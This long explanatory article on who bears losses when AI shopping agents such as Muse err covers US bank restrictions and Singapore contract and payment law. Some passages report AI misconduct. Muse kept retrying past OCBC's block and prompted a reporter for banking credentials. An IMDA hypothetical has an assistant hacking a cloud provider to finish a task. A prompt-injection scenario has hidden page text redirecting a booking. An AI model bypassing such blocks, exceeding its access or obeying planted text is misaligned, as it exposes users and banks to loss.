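Critics of the restrictions can argue that they encourage customers to share their passwords, which banks warn against. A customer who wants an agent to pay her bills can give it limited permission if her bank offers that option, such as payments of up to $200 to companies she has paid before. Otherwise, she must either give up the idea or hand over her password, which lets the agent do anything she can do.

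This objection assumes that blocking often fails, because people would stop sharing their passwords if banks caught every agent at the login page. Banks say they don't catch them all, and the agents that get through will tend to be the ones that look most like human customers. A ban might therefore remove the agents that identify themselves and leave those that hide what they are, the same problem that Amazon's block created for shops.

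The banks' position is reasonable in the short term. Dimon and Moynihan both described their restrictions as lasting until their banks have tools or rules for agents. Letting software move money before then would be reckless. Read-only access also removes one common reason for sharing a password, since an agent that only tracks spending doesn't need one. Several executives told Mills that they would need to find a middle ground because customers will want to use agents. TechRadar's *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue* also expressed hope that banks would stop short of a full ban.

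The objection will grow stronger the longer the banks take. Ward pointed out that corporate treasury systems already give software limited authority to move money and keep a record of what it does. He expects consumers' agents to need the same kind of permissions and limits. Banks therefore have a model to copy, though a company's finance department is better at setting limits than most households.

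### New terms in November

In November the banks moved from blocking agents to deciding who pays for losses when an agent gets past the blocks. Citi changed its online terms to treat anything an outside company's agent does as the customer's own act if the customer gave the agent access to her account. She bears the loss even if somebody hacks the agent, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. JPMorgan and Bank of America had changed their terms earlier, followed by PNC and Citizens, and Wells Fargo's change was due to take effect on 24 November.

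Press accounts differed in tone. PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) presented Citi's new agreement as a warning. In *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, Collins (2026) understood the banks to be telling customers they were on their own if an agent was hacked or made a mistake.

The new terms probably change little when an agent makes a mistake, because the customer in the plumber case would most likely have borne the $600 anyway. If a thief makes the transfer, the bank can't use its terms to treat it as authorised, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let customers sign away their rights under it. A customer whose password is stolen from the agent's supplier may therefore be entitled to the $50 limit despite the terms. The terms could still save the bank money if customers believe them and never make a claim.

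Regulators are reportedly examining whether the banks' liability policies for AI agents are unfair (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 7 December 2026). Meanwhile, an American customer who finds that somebody has hacked her agent should report the loss within two business days, even if her bank's terms make her responsible, because the $50 limit on her liability depends on how soon she tells the bank.

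## Whether an agent's purchase binds the buyer under Singapore contract law

Suppose a customer in Singapore asks Muse to buy one pair of noise-cancelling headphones for no more than S$100, and Muse orders the wrong thing. Her bank's decision on a refund does not settle whether she has a contract with the shop. If she does, she still owes the shop the price after a successful chargeback, because a chargeback does not cancel a contract. Without a contract, the shop must repay her and she must return the goods.

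Under Singapore law, the buyer will usually have a contract with the seller. Her main way to escape it is to argue mistake, and whether that succeeds depends largely on what the seller knew.

### Why Muse is not an agent in the legal sense

In law, an agent is a person or company with authority to make contracts for somebody else. If a customer authorises a human assistant to spend up to S$100 and the assistant spends S$400, the assistant has exceeded that authority, and the customer may not have to pay unless the assistant had apparent authority to spend more.

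Muse cannot be an agent of this kind because it is not a legal person, so it cannot owe duties or be sued. In its guide to the Model Law on Automated Contracting, the United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), describes automated systems as tools with "no independent will or legal personality", whose output is attributed to the people who use them. An order from Muse therefore counts as the customer's own. She can't simply answer that Muse exceeded its authority, so she is in a weaker position than someone who sent a human assistant.

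Singapore's *Electronic Transactions Act 2010* has no general section on attributing automated orders, but its definitions support treating an order placed by Muse as the customer's. The revised edition, which took effect at the end of 2021, defines the originator of a message as the party "by whom, or on whose behalf" it was sent or generated. Muse generates the order on the customer's behalf, which would make the customer the originator.

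Meta is a legal person, so the customer might argue that Meta is her agent and exceeded her S$100 limit. Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, rejected a similar argument about a cryptocurrency exchange in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). It compared the exchange to a messaging app, whose operator does not become an agent when two users make a contract through it. The comparison fits Muse less well, since a messaging app does not choose what its users buy.

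### Contracts that no person reviewed

The Act's definition of an "automated message system" covers a program that starts an action or responds to messages without a person reviewing each action or response. This includes a shop's checkout software and also Muse, at least when it orders under a permission given in advance.

Section 15 of Singapore's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011 edition) covers contracts between an automated system and a person, or between two such systems. A court may not refuse to enforce one "solely on the ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened". *Differences between ETA 1998 and ETA 2010*, from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, gives the example of a seller whose computer accepts orders as long as there is stock. Because of the word "solely", the customer can still object on other grounds, such as mistake.

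Under section 14, a web page that is open to everyone is normally an invitation to make offers. Muse's order is then the offer, and the contract begins when the shop accepts it. The customer can withdraw the order until then. Checkout software may accept an order within seconds, but some shops' terms postpone acceptance until dispatch, so it is worth cancelling a wrong order immediately.

### The right to withdraw an input error

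Section 16 lets a person withdraw the part of a message that contains a mistake, such as typing 11 instead of 1. The right applies only where "a natural person makes an input error" in a message to another party's automated system and that system gives no opportunity to correct it. The person must also report the error as soon as possible and must not have received any material benefit from the goods.

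If Muse enters 11, no natural person has made the error. The customer could argue that Muse's error is hers because the law treats its acts as hers, but this argument is weak. Treating the order as hers determines who is responsible for it and does not make software the "natural person" that the section requires. The section also extends the right to someone "on whose behalf that person was acting", which helps an employer whose human assistant mistypes an order, but still requires a human error. The section follows a United Nations convention, and UNCITRAL gives an unintentional keystroke on a website as an example of what the convention's rule covers.

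The customer may have made the mistake herself by asking Muse for 11 pairs. In that case, a natural person made an input error, but she made it in her message to Muse, and the order to the shop accurately repeats what she typed. The section covers errors in messages to "another party", which in a sale most naturally means the shop. Muse's approval card would also give her a chance to notice the wrong number.

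The buyer's claim is strongest if she takes over Muse's browser and mistypes the quantity on the shop's own page. But a final page where she can review the basket would probably defeat it. The parties can also agree to exclude section 16, so a shop may try to do this in its terms.

Section 16 leaves other rules about errors in place. A customer whose software made the mistake must therefore rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which judges developed for bargains between people.

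### When a mistake undoes a contract

Singapore courts recognise two forms of one-sided mistake, which the Court of Appeal set out in *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, a 2005 case about a wrong price. At common law, a contract is void, as if it had never existed, if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. Judges can infer that knowledge from the circumstances, and deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing.

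The second form comes from equity, a body of rules that judges developed to prevent unfair results. The other side need not have actually known of the mistake if a reasonable person in its position would have, but it must also have behaved unconscionably, for example through sharp practice. The contract is then voidable, which means it stands until the court sets it aside. The court may also consider the mistaken party's carelessness, which could count against a customer who approved an order without reading it.

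The law treats a buyer's mistake about a term of the contract differently from a wrong assumption about the goods. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case of 1871, a racehorse trainer agreed to buy oats after his manager had received a sample, then refused them because they were new and he wanted old ones. The judges held that a buyer who only believes the oats are old must keep them, even if the seller notices the error and stays silent. But the buyer need not keep them if the seller knows that the buyer thinks the seller is promising old oats.

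### Quoine v B2C2

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where people traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It also placed most of the standing orders that kept the market supplied, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program. The program could no longer fetch prices, so it stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Someone had also switched off the alert that should have reported the fault.

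Over the next six days, traders used up the remaining orders. On 19 April the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to cover their loans. It began buying ether for them automatically, at the best price available.

By then the best price came from B2C2, an English trading company whose software normally set its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed the software to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each when there were too few orders to do this. That was about 250 times the market price of roughly 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. One of the two buyers had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account.

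The next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took back the bitcoin. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made a filled order "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a web page that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it had posted the page without telling users that their terms had changed. The judges held that the page was not part of the agreement.

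B2C2 won at trial in the Singapore International Commercial Court (*B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*, 2019). Quoine appealed, arguing mainly that the trades were void for mistake. The appeal court rejected that argument by four judges to one on 24 February 2020.

The majority first held that the trades were contracts, although nobody on either side knew of them when the programs made them. It then had to decide whose knowledge counted. Because B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, the judges looked to Boonen, who had decided what it would do. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to profit from that.

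In their view, he did not. He had chosen the fallback mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and had not thought in detail about how such a trade might occur. His email showed what he knew the next morning, after the contracts had been made.

The trial judge had considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. The appeal judges extended the relevant period up to the moment the contract was made, as the law firm WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* also notes. Otherwise a trader could discover a fault, leave the program running and keep the profit.

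The majority also found no mistake about a term. The buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, much like the man who assumed that his oats were old.

### The dissent and the critics

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed that the trades were not void at common law, but would have let Quoine undo them in equity. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and Boonen's email showed that such a trader would obviously have seen a breakdown. Computers, Mance wrote, are "outworkers, not overlords", and using one does not mean accepting every result of an obvious breakdown. He thought it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep the windfall when it could return it without harm to itself or anyone else.

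The majority considered that approach artificial. The traders had chosen to let programs make their contracts and had not bargained for a right to check the results, so the court should not give them one afterwards. This argument is strong for professional traders who select their own software, but weaker for a shopper, who may have no chance to negotiate with the shop.

Two academics, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had criticised the trial judgment on another ground. They called it unrealistic to expect a programmer to know of a future mistake. If the law instead considered what the person using the program knew, she would not know of the mistake either, and anyone who traded by algorithm would be immune from the law of mistake. The appeal judges answered that a programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, not its details. Their test is still difficult to meet, because the price must be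 one that would "only ever" attract a mistaken buyer.

### A program that nobody can predict

The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, whereas the same request to Muse might produce a different pair of headphones tomorrow. A court could ask Boonen why he chose the number 10, but nobody at Meta chose the customer's headphones. The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for artificial intelligence that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own".

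The case may still apply to Muse better than this difference suggests. When Muse buys the wrong thing, the customer is the mistaken party, and the court has to examine what the shop knew. The shop's checkout usually follows fixed rules that somebody wrote, as B2C2's program did. The court would need a new approach mainly if the shop also used a language model, for instance to negotiate prices. The people running that model might know nothing about a particular sale, which would again raise Low and Mik's worry about immunity.

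Muse's unpredictability matters more to whether there was any mistake about a term. In *Quoine*, both sides accepted that the programs had worked as intended, and the majority described the traders as content with whatever the programs did "within the ambit of their programmed parameters". A customer whose agent ignores her S$100 limit can argue that the order fell outside her parameters. The shop can answer that it never saw the limit and that she chose a tool known to make mistakes. Even if the court accepts her argument, she still has to prove what the shop knew.

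### An order the shop must know is wrong

Suppose the approval card shows one pair at S$99 and the customer accepts, but Muse then enters a quantity of 40 and adds a note asking the shop to gift-wrap "the pair" for her daughter. The order comes to S$3,960. Quantity is a term of the contract, and anyone who read the note would see the mistake.

If an employee reads the order and accepts it anyway, the customer has a strong case that the contract is void. The case is no weaker if the employee suspects the truth and deliberately avoids looking at the note.

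Her case is much harder if the checkout software accepts the order in two seconds and the employee reads it the next morning. He then learns of the mistake too late, as Boonen did. The people who built the checkout knew some orders would be mistakes, but they did not set it up to profit from orders that could only be errors, since a school might really want 40 pairs. A court following the majority's approach could therefore hold her to a S$3,960 order that no human at the shop believed she wanted. Under Mance's approach, it would probably release her, especially if the shop had not yet sent anything.

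The majority's test works better against a seller who deliberately exploits an agent's fault. Suppose a shop learns that a fault makes some agents read S$9,999 as S$99.99, and it lists ordinary headphones at S$9,999 to take advantage of this. The shop knows that no informed buyer would pay that price. The same reasoning applies if the shop learns of the fault later and leaves an old listing in place to exploit it.

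### An order the shop cannot know is wrong

Now suppose Muse orders one pair at S$99, the shop's normal price, but the pair does not work with the customer's phone. The customer has a contract under the majority's approach and almost certainly under Mance's, because a reasonable seller who looked at the order would notice nothing strange.

Even a shop that knew about her phone might be able to hold her to the sale if it never promised that the headphones would fit. She would have made a wrong assumption about what she was buying, like the man with the oats. She would need to show that the shop misled her, or rely on its returns policy or consumer law. The result is similar if Muse spends S$140, because the shop cannot see the limit she gave Muse.

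Muse's double booking in Santa Monica falls between these examples. A hotel that receives two bookings from one guest for the same nights might suspect an error, but guests sometimes book a second room for family. If a Singapore hotel refused to cancel after the guest explained, Mance would treat its insistence on payment as a possible reason for the court to intervene. The majority looked at knowledge and conduct up to the time of the contract, so the hotel's later refusal would probably not help the guest.

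### The UN's model law

UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 as a text for countries to copy into their own statutes. It has no legal force in Singapore unless Parliament enacts it. Unlike the majority's reasoning in *Quoine*, it expressly covers systems whose output nobody can predict.

Article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. To identify that person, a court can look at who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. Meta controls much of how Muse works, but the customer set the task and gets the headphones, so the order would most likely be attributed to her. She could not avoid attribution merely because the result was unexpected. The model law leaves open any claim she may have against the company that supplied the system.

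Article 8, which countries may leave out, would help her more. The shop could not rely on the order if she could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. She would not have to prove sharp practice or what a programmer was thinking. The article's wording is not limited to mistakes about a term.

She would have a good argument about the 40 pairs even if software had accepted the order, although a court would have to decide how much a shop should notice when no person reads its orders. She would still lose over the pair that doesn't fit her phone, because the shop had no reason to know it was the wrong one.

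The shop's best reply would be that she should have expected mistakes, since Meta warns users about them when they register. If that were enough, Article 8 would protect hardly anyone who uses an AI agent. On a fairer reading, the question is whether she could have expected this kind of mistake. She might have expected the agent to buy an unsuitable pair, but not 40 pairs. Under the guide, a court can consider what the user was told about the system, though she may not have understood it. Like section 16, Article 8 applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, so shops could try to exclude it in their terms.

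The countries that negotiated the model law disagreed about whether to include such a rule. Some thought existing law could deal with unexpected results and feared that a special rule would interfere with it, while others wanted one to fill gaps. The countries also considered a rule for determining the state of mind of someone who uses an automated system, but left that to judges.

The majority in *Quoine* also thought existing law was adequate, though it accepted that Parliament might eventually need to legislate. It was considering traders who wrote or chose their own programs. The case for a rule like Article 8 is stronger for shoppers, who cannot inspect the model that buys for them or the checkout that accepts the order. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers, has already adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts, according to its draft of separate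 terms for businesses, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026).

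## Who bears the loss in Singapore: a wrong flight booking traced step by step

A customer in Singapore asks Muse to book a flight to Tokyo that leaves on Friday 12 March and costs no more than S$1,000. Muse finds a non-refundable ticket for S$900, but the flight leaves on Friday 19 March. The approval card shows the airline, price and date. She sees that the price is within her budget, taps accept, and notices the wrong date two days later.

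In October, Umoh used a similar case in Fortune to ask who is responsible when an agent follows the rules but makes the wrong decision, and left the question open. In Singapore, the customer will probably bear the loss, but she can first try to recover the money from the airline, the bank that issued her card, any wallet or insurer that covers the purchase, and Meta. In this example, she paid with a Singapore credit card on the airline's own website, and nobody hacked anything.

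### The airline

The booking almost certainly binds her, because the airline had no reason to suspect that she wanted a different Friday. What she can recover therefore depends on the fare conditions.

Many airlines return the airport taxes on an unused non-refundable ticket, and some let passengers change the date for a fee. Suppose the change costs S$100 and a seat on 12 March now costs S$150 more than she paid. She can get the flight she wanted for another S$250, so that is her loss. If the fare allows no changes, she loses the S$900, less any refunded taxes, and has to buy another ticket.

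Some airlines also allow free cancellation for 24 hours after booking, so it helps to read the confirmation email the same day. Singapore law gives her no general right to change her mind about a flight she booked online. Its consumer cooling-off rules cover sales such as doorstep deals and timeshares.

### The Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act

This Act lets a consumer sue a business over an unfair practice, for up to S$30,000. Unfair practices include making a false claim, and doing, saying or leaving out anything that might reasonably mislead a consumer. The Act's rules on repairing, replacing or refunding defective goods don't cover a flight, because it is a service.

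An airline that clearly displayed 19 March did not mislead anyone. The customer would have a better case if 12 March had sold out and the booking page had moved to the following Friday without saying so. The airline might reply that Muse, not the customer, read the page, but that seems weak if the page would also have misled a human reader, since the Act covers conduct that might mislead a consumer. If the page confused only software, her claim would be much harder to make.

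Even if the page was misleading, the airline can argue that her own oversight caused the loss, because the approval card showed her the real date before she paid.

### The card issuer

None of Mastercard's grounds for a chargeback fits her case. The airline is ready to fly her to Tokyo on the date in the booking, so it has not failed to supply what it sold. The bank's records show the right card and perhaps her own confirmation in the bank's app.

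She could tell the bank that she never authorised the payment. That would be untrue, and Muse's activity log would probably prove it. If the bank believed her and reversed the charge, the airline could cancel the ticket and still claim the fare under the contract.

### The E-Payments User Protection Guidelines

In 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on payments that go wrong. The current version took effect on 16 December 2024. In *Revisions to E-Payments User Protection Guidelines effective 16 December 2024* (2024), Citibank tells customers that the revision puts more emphasis on their own vigilance, and reminds them that they agreed to the duties in the guidelines when they accepted their account terms.

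The guidelines protect individuals and sole proprietors. According to Standard Chartered's *Important Information on the E-Payments User Protection Guidelines*, they generally apply to accounts that can make electronic payments and that either can hold more than S$500 or are credit facilities. OCBC's *e-Payments user protection guidelines* lists credit and debit cards as protected accounts. The customer's card therefore qualifies, but the payment must also be unauthorised or erroneous, the two kinds of payment listed in MariBank's *E-Payment User Protection Guidelines*.

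A payment is unauthorised if somebody makes it without the knowledge and consent of an account user. An account user is the account holder or a person whom the holder and the bank have both authorised to make payments. Muse is not a person and the bank has not authorised it, so only the customer's knowledge and consent count. She knew that S$900 was going to the airline and agreed to it, although she was wrong about the date of the flight.

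The wrong booking is not an "erroneous" transaction under the guidelines, because the payment went to the intended recipient, the airline. The term covers money that reached the wrong recipient, for example because the customer mistyped a phone number in a transfer. In those cases, the bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money but does not have to replace it.

The classification matters for a S$900 payment. Under the 2018 version, summarised by Conventus Law (2018), an account holder was not liable for an unauthorised payment of up to S$1,000 if an independent third party caused the loss and no account user had neglected a duty. She would have paid nothing under that rule if a thief had bought the same ticket, but she pays the full S$900 because she approved the purchase herself.

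### The Shared Responsibility Framework

Since 16 December 2024, Singapore has also had a scheme for some phishing scams, in which a criminal tricks someone into revealing login details. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Shared Responsibility Framework for FIs, telcos and consumers for phishing scams* explains that banks and mobile operators have duties under the scheme to prevent these scams and are expected to compensate victims if they neglect those duties.

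The scheme applies to what MariBank's *Shared Responsibility Framework* calls a "seemingly authorised transaction". Typically, a criminal poses as a real business or government agency and sends the victim a link to a fake website. The victim types in her bank details there, and the criminal uses them to make a payment that looks to the bank like her own.

Responsibility then passes down a fixed order, known as the waterfall:

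1. The bank pays if it neglected one of its duties.
2. If the bank did everything required, the telecom company pays if it neglected one of its own.
3. If both did everything required, the customer bears the loss.

Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* describes a bank's duty to watch for a scammer rapidly emptying an account that held at least S$50,000. The test is whether more than half the balance leaves within 24 hours. Even for an account with exactly S$50,000, that means more than S$25,000, so a S$900 fare would fall far short. Telecom companies must block text messages with a named sender if they come from unauthorised distributors, and filter out messages with malicious links.

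The wrong-date flight involves no impostor, fake website or stolen login, so the waterfall does not apply to the customer's loss, even if her bank or telecom company has neglected its duties in some other respect.

A mistaken purchase therefore appears to fall outside both sets of rules. MAS designed them for payments that the customer did not mean to make, or that went to someone she did not mean to pay. Here she meant to pay this airline S$900, but the booking was wrong.

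### A wallet or an insurer

Link's purchase protection may not be available in Singapore, and it appears to cover goods rather than flights. Travel insurance is also unlikely to help. A policy usually pays for a cancelled trip only when a listed event occurs, such as a serious illness, and choosing the wrong date is not normally listed.

American Express' cover for agents' mistakes is closer to what she needs, but it requires a registered agent and a signed record of the intended purchase. She will most likely get nothing from this group, but she should still check her card benefits, because some cards include travel cover with its own terms.

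### Meta

Reuters found that Meta's terms make users responsible for what Muse does. Meta took the same approach with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that it acquired. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that Moltbook users are solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do. The Moltbook terms do not govern purchases by Muse.

Terms of service can differ between countries, so a customer in Singapore would need to check the version she accepted for any rule on mistaken purchases, any limit on what Meta would pay, and which country's courts would hear a claim. Neither Reuters' finding nor the Moltbook terms settle those points for Muse in Singapore.

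IMDA's discussion paper *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) names two laws that limit disclaimers in certain cases, the Unfair Contract Terms Act and the Fair Trading Act. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act, a business that relies on its standard terms to escape liability to a consumer often has to show that the term is reasonable. These limits only help a customer who would have a claim without the disclaimer.

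A claim for breach of contract looks difficult, because Muse asked her before buying the ticket, as Meta promises it will, and Meta had warned her about mistakes.

She could instead sue for negligence. She would have to show that Meta owed her a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Foreseeability is easy to show, since a wrong date is one of the most predictable mistakes in travel booking. Whether Meta owed her a duty is less certain. IMDA's paper notes that a disclaimer can limit the duty or help to show that it never existed.

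Her best argument on the standard of care would be that the approval card should have compared the booking with her request. Ordinary software could display, "You asked for 12 March. This flight is on 19 March." Such a check would be cheap to add and would catch the kind of mistake a tired person misses. Meta would answer that the card already showed the date.

More than 20 people from Singapore's legal community, including staff of Meta, OpenAI, Google and DBS, took part in the discussions behind IMDA's paper. They considered an imaginary customer, Alice, whose AI assistant tries to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. It can't open the document with her details, so it hacks the cloud company that stores it. Alice has told the assistant to ask before doing anything drastic, but she is asleep and the class is filling up.

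The group suggested judging someone like Alice by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do, and doubted that such a user could be expected to watch an agent constantly. That standard would help somebody whose agent misbehaved overnight much more than it would help the flight customer, because reading the date on a S$900 ticket takes a few seconds and no technical knowledge.

Her own carelessness could also reduce any award. If a court held Meta liable but put half the blame on her, she would receive S$450.

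Proving what went wrong is also hard, because Meta holds the most detailed records. Muse may have misread the airline's calendar or lost track of the date after several searches, or her instruction may have been ambiguous. Some members of IMDA's group thought a claimant might find it nearly impossible to identify the fault in an AI system. Others replied that courts often deal with difficult evidence and can develop the law case by case.

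The group also discussed strict liability, under which a company pays for harm caused by its product even if nobody proves it was careless. Supporters thought this would spare consumers a technical argument about fault. Critics feared that companies would face unlimited claims and that users would take less care. Singapore's existing strict liability rules are narrow and do not cover losses from AI. The European Union's new product liability directive covers defective AI systems that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. However, it applies to injury and damage to property or data, so a traveller could not use it to recover a wasted fare.

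Cost need not prevent a claim. Singapore's Small Claims Tribunals hear claims of up to S$20,000 over contracts for services, and the parties appear without lawyers. But the tribunals may not be able to hear a negligence claim over lost money, and bringing in the company that supplies Muse could be difficult if it is based abroad. The customer may do better to send Meta the log and ask for a goodwill refund.

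### The customer

If none of these requests succeeds, she bears the loss. That agrees with the advisory that Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, Government Technology Agency and IMDA prepared together (Lee, 2026, *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*) and issued on 6 November, nine days after Muse's launch. "You remain responsible for how you use AI agents," the agencies wrote, adding that users may also be liable for what the agents do, depending on the circumstances and the law.

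An advisory cannot make anyone liable, and this one allows for other answers. Sumyutha Sivamani, a partner at the law firm RPC Premier Law, thinks responsibility could fall on the consumer, the AI company or the merchant, according to *OCBC blocks AI agents like Muse from transacting on users’ behalf* (Koh and Chee, 2026). In the flight example, however, the merchant did nothing wrong and the AI company asked for approval.

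### If the approval card had shown the right date

Suppose the card said 12 March, the customer accepted it, and Muse then booked 19 March. Her bank would probably still treat the payment as authorised, because she agreed to pay this airline S$900.

Her claim against Meta would be much stronger, because she read the card as a careful user should. An approval step is of little use if the agent can then order something else, and Meta could hardly blame her for missing a mistake that the card didn't show. She should take a screenshot of the card, because without it she may be unable to prove what it said.

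### If Muse had not asked for approval

The result depends on what she had already allowed. If she had given Muse standing permission to book flights under S$1,000, she had consented in advance, and the bank would probably treat the payment as hers. The November advisory recommends approving each action separately instead of choosing "always allow".

If she only asked Muse to compare fares, she neither knew about the payment nor agreed to it, which gives her the strongest case under the MAS guidelines. The bank might argue that she agreed to purchases by saving her card in Muse, but people save cards in many apps without agreeing to buy whatever the app picks. She would also have a good claim against Meta, because it promised that Muse would always ask first, and a false claim about a service can be an unfair practice under the Fair Trading Act.

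The bank could argue that the guidelines are meant for payments made by another person, and Muse is software. Courts have not settled whether that argument holds for AI agents. But it would be odd for a customer to have less protection against a payment she knew nothing about just because a program made it.

### If planted text had misled Muse

The November advisory also warns of prompt injection. Suppose a travel page contains hidden text saying that the airline has cancelled every flight on 12 March and that agents should book 19 March. Muse then proposes a flight on 19 March, and the customer approves the booking.

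If the airline is real and had nothing to do with the text, her position with the airline and the bank hardly changes. She still consented to the payment, and the airline still has a seat for her. She has a somewhat better argument against Meta, which knew such attacks were possible, but she would have to show its defences were unreasonably weak.

She is better off if the text sends Muse to a fake airline than to a real one. If the fake airline takes S$900 and issues no ticket, she has an ordinary chargeback claim because the seller supplied nothing.

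The Shared Responsibility Framework would probably not cover either version. In the scams it describes, a criminal obtains a customer's login and makes the payment himself, whereas here her own agent paid. The case would be harder if Muse entered her stored banking password on a fake bank page. The criminal would then have her login, as in ordinary phishing, but he would have got it from software instead of a person.

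### If she had shared her bank password

Suppose the customer had given Muse her online banking password so it could pay the airline by bank transfer. If Muse books the wrong date, the payment is still one she wanted. She also can't use a card chargeback if the airline fails to provide the flight.

The password matters more if a criminal steals it from the agent's supplier and spends S$900. She did not consent to that payment, so it is unauthorised. But the MAS guidelines require customers to keep passwords, PINs and one-time codes secret. A customer can be liable for the whole loss if she was reckless, which can include deliberately ignoring a duty. The S$1,000 protection in the 2018 version also excluded losses caused by a customer's failure to meet her duties. In the United States, the $50 limit might still apply to her.

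She might argue that she trusted a well-known company to keep the password safe. That argument is becoming harder to make because DBS, OCBC and UOB have warned customers not to share their banking credentials with AI agents.

| What happened | Refund through the bank | Claim against Meta | Who probably bears the S$900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She approved a card showing the wrong date | Unlikely | Weak | The customer |
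| The card showed the right date but Muse booked another | Unlikely | Fairly strong | The customer, unless Meta pays |
| Muse did not ask, but had standing permission to book | Unlikely | Weak | The customer |
| Muse did not ask, and she had requested only a comparison | Possible, as an unauthorised payment | Strong | The bank, the airline or Meta |
| Planted text led to a real airline, and she approved | Unlikely | Uncertain | The customer |
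| Planted text led to a fake airline | Likely, through a chargeback | May not be needed | The fake seller or its bank |
| She shared her bank password and Muse booked the wrong date | Unlikely | Weak | The customer |
| She shared her bank password and a thief stole it from the supplier | Doubtful | Depends on how the thief got it | Probably the customer |

### What Singapore's banks have said

OCBC has taken the firmest position on Muse. Koh and Chee reported on 6 December that the bank had blocked outside agents, including Muse, from its internet and mobile banking. Hadar Michaelis, its head of group technology information security, cited concerns about security, privacy and accountability.

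Muse got past the block when The Straits Times tested it. It was denied access at first, but it kept trying without further instructions until it reached the login page, then prompted the reporter for her credentials. A customer might reasonably assume that the bank had let Muse in. If she typed in her password, she would breach her duty to keep it secret.

DBS's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, said in November that every bank now has to examine its terms and decide whether a customer's AI agent counts as the customer or as a third party. If the agent counts as the customer, the bank can treat all its payments as the customer's own, as Citi's new American terms do. If it counts as a third party, the customer can more easily argue that she did not consent to a payment, but the bank can ask why she gave a third party access.

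DBS discourages customers from giving agents their credentials and is studying how agents could safely make lower-risk transactions. A spokesman said the bank had seen no unauthorised access to accounts by outside agents, but would not say whether it blocks such agents. Lee Zhu Kuang, who heads UOB's innovation group, wants better systems for consent, authentication and checking agents' actions to be in place before people use agents widely for payments. Standard Chartered blocks outside agents from its systems but is designing a controlled route for agents that act for organisations.

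These are individual banks' positions, not a common rule from the Association of Banks in Singapore, and none of them covers who should pay for a wrong flight. The blocks also apply to bank accounts, while Muse bought the ticket by entering card details on an airline's website. In the United States, JPMorgan also blocks agents from using its customers' credit cards. If a Singapore bank had done the same and recognised Muse, it would have refused the S$900 payment and prevented the loss.

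### What the regulators have said

The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which IMDA launched on 22 January 2026, is mainly guidance for organisations. The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the framework lists unauthorised payments among the risks. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

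That principle seems to favour the flight customer, since Meta supplies and runs Muse. But the framework creates no right to compensation, so she would still have to prove a claim under existing law. Under the framework, organisations should also tell users what an agent can do, what data it can access and what the users themselves are responsible for, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains. A company that gives clear warnings follows the framework and strengthens its defence against a customer who ignored them.

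MAS has been clearer about AI that banks supply. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that financial institutions are accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even when another company developed or operates it. If the customer had booked through an assistant in her bank's app, she could have cited those guidelines, but they do not make her bank accountable for an agent she brought herself.

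MAS has not yet said who is responsible when such agents get a transaction wrong. Its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, raised the question at the Singapore Fintech Festival on 19 November: "If agents transact incorrectly or beyond their instruction, who bears responsibility?" Goh (2026), in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, reports that Chia advised consumers not to share their logins with agents because the safeguards are still insufficient.

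Chia also announced that MAS would develop a "know your agent" protocol. A bank would use it to learn who the agent is, whom it represents, what authority and instructions it has, and how reliable it is. The bank could then decide what to allow and give the agent its own secure channel, so customers would no longer have to share passwords.

The protocol should help most when Muse pays without permission or a thief pretends to be the customer's agent. It would catch the wrong date only if the bank received both the customer's instruction to fly on 12 March and the details of the ticket. In an ordinary card payment, the bank sees an airline charging S$900, which is within the S$1,000 she had allowed Muse to spend.
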